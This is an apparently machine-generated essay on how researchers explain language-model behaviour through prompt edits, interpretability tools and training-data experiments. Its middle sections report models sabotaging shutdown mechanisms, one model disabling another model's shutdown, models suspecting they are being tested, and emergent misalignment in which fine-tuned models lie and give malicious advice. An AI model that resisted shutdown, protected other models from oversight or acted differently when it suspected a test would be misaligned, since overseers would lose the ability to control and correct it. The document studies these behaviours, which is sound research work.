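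A precision of 80% is difficult to interpret, because a reader might have predicted many of those answers without any explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has a predictor guess the model's answer twice, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use the same comparison and divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

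normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raised accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested the explanations that 18 models gave of their own decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and found gains of 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and swerving into four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

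Predictions are harder to score when many outputs would be acceptable. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) checks whether the model's output falls within the set of outputs the reader expected, but notes that people can't list the whole set. A simpler solution is to ask a fixed yes-or-no question about one aspect of the output, like the one about Gemma's range.

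### CHIVE

The Gemma investigation is one of thousands that Karvonen and colleagues carried out with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system they released in August 2026 that automates the procedure. CHIVE has four steps:

1. *Sample.* The model under study gives 30 responses to each prompt. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
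2. *Screen.* A second model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them, and writes the yes-or-no question.
3. *Investigate.* An AI agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new responses, and measures the change in the rate.
4. *Verify.* A separate AI judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

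An investigation costs about $1 to $2 and can find a cause that the model's reasoning leaves out. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, was asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*. In its written reasoning, it mentioned that the show had been a big hit, but not that it was first on the list. When the agent moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

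Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they use only the measured effects of the edits to evaluate other methods. They turn each edit into a claim that it changes the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard the cases in between. Even the false claims are plausible, since each describes an edit that the agent considered worth trying.

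### Reading activations and reading the transcript

The researchers used these claims to test whether looking inside a model helps predict the effect of an edit. A predictor, normally Claude Opus 4.8, received a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also consult a tool up to five times. The tools included an *activation oracle*, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations; a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes a given activation in words; and a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks an activation down into features, each with a short label.

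The scores below are for claims about Gemma. Each score is the probability that the predictor rated a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect prediction would score 1.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
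| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, when more tool calls were made, and after another model spent the night trying to find better ways to use the tools.

The natural-language autoencoder's outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 3 of 479 true claims. They gave the predictor vaguer supporting hints for 47% of true claims but also for 30% of false ones, and most of the information in those hints was already in the transcript.

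Some outputs helped the predictor, but others misled it. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video platform Twitch. The user had not named a channel, so Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

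Earlier studies had found similar tools useful for uncovering behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves unusual content in the activations, which stands out because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. Ordinary parts of the prompt cause natural behaviours, so no similar anomaly appears in the activations.

The experiment shows that these three tools did not help predictors identify causes of this kind, but it does not show that mechanisms are irrelevant. Because the labels come from running the edits, every cause in the test is one that editing the prompt can reveal. The researchers also excluded tools that change activations, since using one would come close to running the experiment. Testing conditional irrelevance would require changing activations while keeping the proposed cause in the prompt fixed.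 Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether activations lack the causal information or the tools fail to extract it.

Anthropic, where three of the four researchers work, uses similar tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. Those reports often concern what a model believed in cases where nobody can run a clean prompt experiment. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools can be valuable there, but advise treating causal claims based on their outputs only as suggestive evidence. In a note added to the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers says internal tools seem more promising for cases where a model might refrain from harm because it recognises a test but doesn't write this down, or might knowingly give an answer whose flaws people can't spot.

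### Training models to predict the effect of edits

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results as training data. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 about its own, with each model learning to answer yes or no. On claims from new investigations, both models did nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it read the same transcripts.

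They also improved on a different task. The researchers added a hint to a question, such as a user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, and asked the model whether removing the hint would change its answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. Afterwards it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model improved less on the personal disputes, and answered yes in only 11% of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its answer.

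This ability does not seem to come from introspection, because a different model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour just as well. For explanations in words, however, Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped predictors more than those of other models, even stronger ones. The tasks differ too much for either result to refute the other. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write such explanations, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the models confidently described effects that often did not occur.

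### The shutdown experiments

Prompt experiments can change how researchers interpret behaviour much more alarming than a coding error. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a series of maths problems. One explanation was that the models valued their own survival. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested a simpler explanation, that the instructions did not make clear whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown mattered more.

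In a modified version of Palisade's setup, the model ran a command to fetch each problem and had to submit its answers at the end. The third time it ran the command, a message warned that running it again would shut the model down. Complying meant leaving the task unfinished. The researchers counted a response as compliant only if the model ran the command immediately, so saving its work first counted as non-compliance. They tested each version 1,000 times with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

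| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance notice that a shutdown might come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown coming after the model submits its answers | 100% |

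OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. If the models had strongly valued their own survival, the threat of being wiped should have increased resistance. The last version is particularly informative because it removes the conflict without adding an instruction about priorities. When Gemini failed to comply despite advance notice, its written reasoning referred to the need to finish the task or save its progress, which is consistent with these results.

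Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than Google DeepMind's. The researchers concluded that the models are so sensitive to wording that the setup is a poor test for self-preservation, though they could not rule out a mild preference for it.

A critic commenting on the post objected that "ambiguity" was the wrong explanation. The critic argued that the model recognises that a shutdown would obstruct its goal, but a sufficiently explicit instruction outweighs that reasoning. A defender of the study replied that the results can be explained by a model simply pursuing the task in front of it, and that a person can limit this by stating priorities clearly. The critic thought the same reasoning about goals would lead models to resist shutdown in many other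 situations. The rewording can't distinguish between these accounts, because a sentence that gives shutdown priority both removes an ambiguity and adds a strong reason to comply.

A similar argument arose in 2026 over models that protect other models from shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which, in 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had worked well with. A Google DeepMind team had found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal. Song, a researcher on the newer experiments, told Fortune that the prompts had no such language. If so, that language can't explain the new result, although something else in the prompts might.

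### How prompt experiments go wrong

An edit may change more than the experimenter intended. Google DeepMind clarified its instructions to give the shutdown priority, but it also told the model to keep running the command, because Gemini had sometimes tried to accept the shutdown by doing nothing. That second instruction could account for part of the rise from 84% to 100%. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a study of model misbehaviour, found careful edits by far the most effective way to verify a hypothesis, but it also raises the problem of knowing what an edit has changed.

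Replacing even one name in a prompt can change several things. When Qwen3-8B was asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, it wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. With a fictional name instead, the count fell to 3 of 30. The model associates many facts with Wilson's name, so the edit doesn't show which one mattered. Karvonen and colleagues had a judge flag edits that altered several factors, which removed about a tenth of their claims. They also recreated each edit from a description of its purpose and tested it again, and about 90% gave the same result. When different versions of an edit give the same result, an accidental difference in wording is less likely to be the cause.

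Some behaviours are overdetermined, meaning that more than one sufficient cause is present. Suppose a model refuses a request containing two alarming phrases, either of which would be enough to trigger the refusal. Removing either one alone leaves the refusal rate unchanged, so an experimenter who edits one phrase at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. They have to remove both, then restore each one separately. Karvonen and colleagues' hint experiments have a related problem. When a hint agrees with the answer the model would have given anyway, removing it doesn't change the answer, but the same hint might still sway the model on a harder question. Gemma's parameter names show the opposite pattern, since changing either name removed most of the error.

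A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. In the original shutdown setup, Gemini questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the non-compliant runs. With advance notice, there were far fewer non-compliant runs, but Gemini questioned the message in 89% of them. An edit that makes a scenario more or less plausible can change behaviour by changing that suspicion. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that conflicting directives and nudges can also produce behaviour that looks interesting but is an artefact of the test. Experimenters can vary how realistic the scenario is, but it is hard to build a convincing test of seriously harmful behaviour.

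Finally, an explanation may hold for only one prompt. Some of the behaviours CHIVE found, such as the name a model gives the hero of a story, changed after minor rewording for no apparent reason. In Woodward's terms, explanations of such behaviours have little stability. Other explanations held across more prompts. For example, one model replaced a user's data with a sine wave when converting code to MATLAB, and the agent found the same substitution with other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript.

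Sampling more responses to the same prompt makes the estimate for that prompt more precise, but it doesn't show whether the explanation holds for other prompts. To find out whether parameter names mislead Gemma in general, an experimenter would have to rename them in many different functions. A few responses to each of 100 functions would be more useful for this than thousands of responses to one.

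## Explaining a behaviour by the training data

Renaming Gemma's parameters did not change its weights. The training data that shaped those weights may explain why the names mislead Gemma at all.

### Changing the data and training again

Under Woodward's minimal condition, training data causes a behaviour if changing only the data would change the behaviour. To test this, researchers train one copy of a model on the original data and another on altered data, then give both the same prompts. The two datasets should differ only in the property suspected of causing the behaviour. Few people can afford to train a large language model from scratch, so most of these experiments use fine-tuning, in which developers continue training an existing model on a much smaller dataset. The results then show how the smaller dataset affects a model that has already been trained in a particular way.

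*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) used this method on a question about grammar. English speakers say "donate a book to the library" but seldom "donate the library a book". One theory is that learners avoid the second form because they keep encountering the first where the second could have been used. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from OpenAI, on data that amplified, weakened or reversed this evidence, and on a control dataset. The model's preference score shifted by +0.73 when the evidence was amplified, −0.43 when it was weakened and −0.29 when it was reversed, but by only +0.03 with the control data. The first three shifts went in the predicted direction in all five repetitions of the training.

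People often make a weaker claim, that a behaviour resembles something in the training data. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. When researchers supplied the start of a response in which the model mentioned a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. This goal is common in stories about dangerous AI, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged it. They reasonably infer that it came from such stories, but the resemblance alone does not show what the model would have written without them in its training data. An experiment they cite, by Tice and colleagues, comes closer to showing this because it changed the training data. Adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of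 well-behaved AI made it behave better.

A dataset can also cause a behaviour that it doesn't resemble. Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, describes two cases in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. In one, his team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless biographical facts that together fit Adolf Hitler, such as his taste in music. The model then gave its name as Hitler and expressed his political views, although the data mentioned neither. In the other, a model with a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers, and the team removed any that might be associated with owls. A second model trained on the remaining numbers also came to prefer owls. The effect was much weaker when the two models came from different original models.

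### Predicting errors from the training task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned from language models' training to their behaviour. The models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text, so the researchers expected them to be more accurate when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant. They also expected models to do better on common tasks than on equally difficult rare ones, and sometimes better on probable inputs. Biologists reason similarly about Clark's nutcracker, a bird that survives by finding thousands of seeds it has buried. It has a better spatial memory than the scrub jay, a related bird that relies much less on buried seeds.

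Experiments on eleven tasks supported the predictions. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | What differed | Accuracy, more probable case | Accuracy, less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of some words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | How common the variant of Pig Latin is | 42% | 23% |
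| Encode a sentence in a cipher | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

One comparison used two ciphers that differ only in how far they shift each letter. A shift of 13 places is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence shifted by 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was shifted by 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

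McCoy and colleagues derived their predictions from the training task, so their results are stronger evidence than a resemblance noticed afterwards. But they varied only the tasks, not the training; nobody trained a second GPT-4 on text in which ciphers with a shift of 12 were common. The experiments show directly that accuracy depended on probability, but it is still an inference that next-word prediction caused this dependence.

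The figures are also dated, since they describe GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as they were in 2023. McCoy and colleagues left the later training stage, where models learn to follow instructions, to future work. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. That training adds a task the original analysis did not cover, so GPT-4's scores cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect in those models.

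### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley, Evans and colleagues reported a case with much better experimental controls. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The resulting model also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. Asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes listed leading Nazis. It also lied more often and gave malicious advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. They discovered it by accident, and most of the other AI researchers they surveyed before publishing did not predict it.

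In a 2025 interview with Evans, the podcast host Daniel Filan says the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 6% of the time on questions the team had fixed in advance, and 20% of the time on questions chosen because they often produced such answers. The original GPT-4o gave almost none in thousands of samples. The 20% figure is useful for comparing datasets, but it overstates how often the fine-tuned model would misbehave on questions that weren't chosen this way.

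To find out what in the data was responsible, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on other datasets:

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to open-ended questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | 6% or 20%, depending on the questions |
| Secure code for almost the same requests | None, or about 1–2% |
| Insecure code that the user asks for, to study security | Mostly gone |
| Helpful answers to harmful requests | Very few |

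The secure code shows that training on code was not enough to cause the misbehaviour. Insecure code was not enough either, because its effect mostly disappeared when the user had a legitimate reason to ask for it. The misbehaviour depended on the combination of a hidden flaw and a user who had not requested one. The last dataset tests whether fine-tuning had just removed the model's safeguards. A model trained to answer harmful requests would explain how to build a bomb but seldom gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. The model trained on insecure code refused most requests about bombs but sometimes volunteered harmful advice.

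"Insecure code" is still too narrow a description of the cause, as "scarlet" was for the pigeon. Training on harmful medical advice or wrong answers to maths questions has a similar effect, and training on recommendations of notoriously bad films has a smaller one. Insecure code also affects weaker models much less than GPT-4o. Evans suggests this may be because they don't recognise what makes the code harmful to the user. If so, part of the cause is what the model had already learned.

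Bad behaviour in the training data may not be the only cause of emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry answers written by people on a question-and-answer site. The answers with the most downvotes caused broad misalignment, but so did those with the most upvotes, to a lesser degree, even though nothing about a good chemistry answer suggests malice. This may be because any further training can overwrite some of a model's earlier safety training, which Zhang and colleagues discuss as one source of emergent misalignment.

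### The general solution and the narrow one

The control datasets explain why a model misbehaved after training on insecure code but not after training on secure code. They don't explain why it didn't just learn to write insecure code and otherwise behave as before, which would also have fitted the data.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, tried to produce this narrower result. They worked with models of up to 32 billion parameters and with datasets such as subtly wrong medical advice. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not work. They then added a penalty for any change in the model's behaviour on other subjects, so that training had to minimise

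error on the bad medical advice + λ × divergence from the original model on other subjects.

The divergence compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token, and is zero when those probabilities are identical. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, models learned to give bad medical advice without becoming broadly misaligned. These networks can therefore implement a narrow solution, but ordinary fine-tuning produces a different one.

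Soligo and colleagues found three differences between the solutions:

- *Efficiency.* For a given size of change to the weights, the general solution fits the training data better.
- *Stability.* Small disturbances to the general solution do less damage to that fit.
- *Significance.* For a given size of change to the weights, the general solution has a larger effect on the model's predictions for the kind of text it first learned from.

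Training repeatedly makes small corrections that improve the fit, so it makes sense that training would reach the more efficient solution. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge limits to this explanation, since their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and they have not tested whether the measures can predict how a model will generalise from new data.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a better-behaved solution without adding a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied the learning schedule, which controls how large the corrections are at each stage of training. They wanted a run that fitted the data at least as well as another but behaved clearly better on other subjects. The apparent differences between runs shrank as they collected more responses, and they found no strong example. The runs either all reached the same solution or reached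 different solutions that were about equally misaligned.

Whether the data are a sufficient explanation therefore depends on the contrast. They explain why the model became broadly misaligned rather than staying as it was, provided developers fine-tune it in the usual way. They can't explain why it became broadly rather than narrowly misaligned. Adding the penalty to the training objective changes that outcome even with the same bad advice, so the objective is not conditionally irrelevant given the data.

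### Persona as a higher-level variable

Evans suggests that the general solution is easier to learn because it corresponds to a more familiar character. The training data contains many people who are malicious in general, but hardly anyone who is kind and honest about everything except Python code. On this view, fine-tuning changes the character that the model portrays when it acts as an assistant.

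Researchers call such a character a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. A person who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have one persona, because the persona and the situation together predict what the person writes. According to Marks and colleagues, models learn to simulate many personas from their initial training data, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the system behaves. If they are right, persona is a higher-level variable between the data and the behaviour. Many different datasets could produce the same persona, and someone who knew the persona would not need to know which dataset had produced it.

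Marks and colleagues turn this into a rule for predicting the effect of a training example, which is that the Assistant will become more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt. The rule accounts for why training on insecure code has a different effect when a student requests the code than when an unsuspecting user receives it. It also fits a result from Evans's team, who trained a model to answer questions with bird names that went out of use after the nineteenth century. When asked about recent inventions, the model mentioned the electric telegraph. The rule also predicts that, if a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential, training it to claim that it doesn't know them should make it more willing to lie in general, but training it to say that it can't share them should not.

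Probability theory gives a stricter version of the idea, in which each training example serves as evidence about who is speaking:

new odds of malicious to helpful = old odds × (chance of the response from a malicious assistant ÷ chance of it from a helpful one).

Suppose a malicious assistant is at first 1,000 times less likely than a helpful one. The malicious one writes insecure code unasked 50% of the time, and the helpful one does so 1% of the time, so each example of such code multiplies the odds of the malicious assistant by 50. After two examples the malicious assistant is 2.5 times as likely as the helpful one, and after three it is 125 times as likely. If the user asks for insecure code, both assistants are equally likely to supply it, so the odds don't change.

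The same calculation shows why the data can't favour a general solution over a narrow one, or the reverse. An assistant that is malicious only about code would write insecure code just as often as one that is malicious about everything, so the examples would not change the odds between them. Whichever was more likely before fine-tuning would still be more likely afterwards.

Marks and colleagues think this strict version is somewhat too strong. It fits even emergent misalignment poorly, since thousands of examples should make the malicious persona almost certain, yet most answers stayed normal. This may be partly because a malicious character can give a harmless answer to a neutral question. Evans also thinks the old helpful persona remains alongside the new ones, so the model is a mixture of them.

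Researchers could test whether persona makes the remaining detail irrelevant by comparing models that have the same persona but different training data. If the models responded differently to the same prompts, the data would matter in some way that persona did not capture. The test needs a measure of persona that is independent of the behaviour it is meant to explain. For example, researchers could score a model's traits on one set of questions and use the scores to predict its answers to another. Without such a measure, they could explain any difference between two models by attributing slightly different personas to them, and the explanation would be as empty as the "confusing prompt".

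Zhang and colleagues did not run this test, but some of their results bear on it. A misaligned model's harmlessness scores could range from 73 to 99 across questions (higher is more harmless). A single persona could produce that range, since it may respond differently to different situations. But the pattern across questions also varied with the fine-tuning data, whereas a single "misaligned" persona should have produced much the same pattern whether the same model was fine-tuned on financial advice or on insecure code. Models trained on insecure code also gave more code-like answers to unrelated questions, an effect of the dataset that a description of their values would leave out. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the persona framework may be correlational rather than mechanistic, although OpenAI researchers have increased and decreased the misbehaviour by changing an internal feature that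 they link to a toxic persona.

The owl experiment is harder to explain by persona alone. A list of numbers gives no hint that its author likes owls. A model with a different origin should also have learned the preference from such a hint, because models from different companies learn from similar text. The preference seems to have passed through some connection between numbers and owls that is specific to one family of networks.

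Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They ask whether someone who fully understood the Assistant's traits would ever be surprised by the system's behaviour, and describe one way this could happen. A developer might train a system to keep users engaged, and the system might learn to switch to whichever persona each user finds most engaging. The system as a whole would then behave as if it had the goal of keeping users engaged, even though no single persona had that goal.

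Marks and colleagues also report an odd finding with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, and had it continue the user's message rather than reply as the Assistant. The model gave an 88% probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Across many versions of the message, the same model before its assistant training typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected what the model wrote as the user. They do not think that observations like this settle how much of a system's behaviour the persona explains.

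### Why training experiments are hard to interpret

Most training experiments on large models are too expensive to run, but researchers can estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. An influence function estimates how the model's error on a chosen output would change if training had given one example slightly more or less weight. The calculation assumes that a small change in the data leads to a small and regular change in the model's parameters, which is only approximately true of large networks. Influence functions are therefore better for choosing which data to alter in a training experiment than for replacing the experiment.

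Even an exact score for each example could be misleading when the training data contains more than enough examples to produce a behaviour. Evans's team found that about 70 of the 90 facts about Hitler were enough to produce the effect, so each individual fact would probably score near zero.

Chance is another obstacle. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, including the order of the examples and often the starting values of some weights. Evans says that training the same model repeatedly on the same data produces different amounts of misalignment. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used three seeds to study biases in language models, notes that researchers rarely compare several seeds because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

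Collecting more responses does not solve this problem. Suppose one model trained on dataset A misbehaves in 12% of responses and one trained on dataset B in 20%. Ten thousand responses from each would establish that the two models differ, but the cause could be the data or the seed. To find out, researchers would have to train several models on each dataset and check whether the gap between datasets is large compared with the variation within each. In the GPT-2 experiment, the shift ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 across seeds with amplified data and never exceeded 0.06 with control data, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

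Seeds can matter even when they seem to make no difference during the initial training. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small networks on the same statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The networks differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data, and their final errors all fell within a 5% band. They then fine-tuned each network to calculate the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On new examples of this kind, the typical network reached 89% accuracy. On examples that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% across the networks.

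A network's error after initial training poorly predicted whether it would generalise. Only 15 of the 278 networks reached 30% on the mixed examples, and only 2 of those 15 were among the 27 networks with the lowest initial error. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than changing the initial training seed.

Yang and Park traced the difference to how the networks represented the cities internally. They took two networks that generalised badly and trained their activations to match those of a network that generalised well. After fine-tuning, the two reached 28% and 27% accuracy on the mixed examples. When they were trained to match the good network's outputs instead, accuracy stayed at about 7%, even though the outputs became more alike. The data and the outputs together therefore don't fully explain this difference in generalisation. The main experiments used a small artificial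 world, but copying activations from the later layers also improved generalisation in two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

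## Checking the comparison with a gas

To explain why some of their networks generalised and others did not, Yang and Park had to examine how the networks represented cities. Some critics expect little from studying a network's parts, because other sciences of large systems do well without studying the parts. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in May 2025, makes this case.

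### The argument from complex systems

Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by measuring each neuron's contribution. The essay places neural networks in the same class of complex systems, in which huge numbers of components affect one another through many weak, nonlinear connections. Such a system behaves in ways that a small collection of the same components does not.

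Experiments seem to support the comparison. A language model passes its input through a series of layers, each doing one stage of the computation. Models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers delete entire layers. If deleting a whole layer has little effect, the exact value of one activation in it can hardly matter. The essay therefore recommends working from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons (an approach called representation engineering) rather than with single neurons or circuits.

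The essay also argues that a mechanistic explanation would have to be impossibly short for a person to understand it. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. The explanation would be about a billion times smaller than the model, and it would leave out details that include the rare cases where failures are most dangerous.

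This second argument fits badly with the first. Listing the position and velocity of every molecule in 24 litres of air takes more than 10²⁴ numbers, yet the amount of gas, its volume and its temperature are enough to fix its pressure. A gas therefore allows the kind of compression that the essay considers unlikely for a network. Top-down explanations also have to be readable by people, so they would lose the rare cases too. Whether a network resembles a gas needs to be checked one condition at a time.

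### Why temperature and pressure are enough

The pressure on a container's wall is the total force of the molecules striking it, divided by the wall's area. Temperature is proportional to the molecules' average energy of motion. Several facts about gases allow a few such quantities to replace all the molecular detail.

A gas has an enormous number of interchangeable molecules. If two nitrogen molecules traded positions and velocities, nothing about the gas would change. Apart from brief collisions, each molecule also moves almost unaffected by the others, so how hard one hits the wall is almost independent of how hard a distant one does.

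Collisions bring the gas to equilibrium, where its large-scale properties stop changing. In ordinary air, a molecule collides billions of times a second, which quickly spreads energy and erases the effects of the starting arrangement. Before that happens, such as just after someone opens a valve between a hot tank and a cold one, no single temperature describes the gas.

Physicists also rely on a separation of scales. A molecule in ordinary air travels less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre between collisions. A pressure gauge is so large and responds so slowly by comparison that it registers only the combined effect of a vast number of impacts.

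Finally, the exceptions are negligible. In principle, all the molecules in a box could move back and forth along parallel lines, pressing on only two of the six walls. But such arrangements make up a zero fraction of all possible ones (they have measure zero), and the slightest disturbance would destroy them.

Even for a gas, some questions need more detail. Woodward's example in *Batter (man)ing Fundamentalism* is specific heat. In the classical theory, heat spreads equally over all the ways a molecule can store energy. A two-atom nitrogen molecule has seven: movement in three directions, rotation about two axes, and the motion and stretching involved in vibration. Each adds R/2 to the heat needed to warm a mole of the gas by one degree at constant volume, where R is the gas constant, 8.31 joules. The predicted value is 3.5R, or 29.1 joules, but the measured value at room temperature is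 about 20.8 joules, or 2.5R.

Quantum mechanics explains the difference. A molecule can take up vibrational energy only in whole steps, and for nitrogen one step is about eleven times the typical thermal energy at room temperature, so hardly any molecules vibrate. Pressure depends only on how molecules move through space, so an engineer can explain a rise in pressure by a rise in temperature without knowing quantum mechanics. To explain how much heat the rise in temperature took, the engineer must either use quantum mechanics or measure the specific heat and take its value as given.

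### What correlation does to an average

Suppose a quantity is the average of contributions from N parts, and each contribution has a standard deviation of σ, meaning that it typically lies about σ from its mean. If the contributions are independent, the standard deviation of the average is σ/√N. For a mole of gas, with about 6 × 10²³ molecules, that is roughly 10⁻¹² σ, far too small for any gauge to detect.

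The result changes if the contributions tend to vary together. When every pair has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average is

σ × √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

The average of a million independent parts has a standard deviation of 0.001σ. If each pair of parts has a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.1σ, the same as for 100 independent parts. Adding more parts would hardly reduce this, because the correlation's contribution to the variance does not shrink as N grows.

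Neighbouring molecules in a real gas do affect one another, but the effect fades over a short distance. If each molecule had a correlation of 0.5 with ten neighbours and none with the rest, the fluctuations would be about 2.4 times as large as with full independence and would still shrink as 1/√N. An average is much less reliable when all the parts are slightly correlated than when each is strongly correlated with a few others.

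Unequal contributions can also prevent variation from averaging out. If one part supplies half of a weighted average, the result varies by at least 0.5σ, however many other parts share the remaining half.

Language models have enough parts for averaging to work if the parts contribute independently. The average of 10 billion independent contributions would vary only 0.00001 times as much as a single contribution. But the weights are independent only at the start, when they are random numbers. Training adjusts all of them to reduce the same error, and each correction depends on the current values of the other weights. No general law ensures that the resulting contributions are independent or similar in size, so researchers have to test this by experiment.

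### One weight among billions

Removing some parts is one way to test whether they are interchangeable. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues set a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, a Meta model with about 7 billion weights. They measured the model's accuracy on standard tests and its perplexity, which is a measure of how badly it predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model does about as badly as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens at each step.

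| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| One "super weight" removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| The 7,000 largest other weights removed | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| Super weight removed, but the large activation it produces restored | 50.1% | 721 |

After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4% as the next word. Without the super weight, the most probable next word was "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues found at most six such weights in any model they examined.

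The super weight is in an early layer, where it amplifies an already large number into an enormous activation that persists through the rest of the network. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) had described such activations, which are largely the same for every input and can be 100,000 times larger than others. Restoring the activation recovers less than half of the lost accuracy (last row of the table), so the super weight must also affect the network in other ways.

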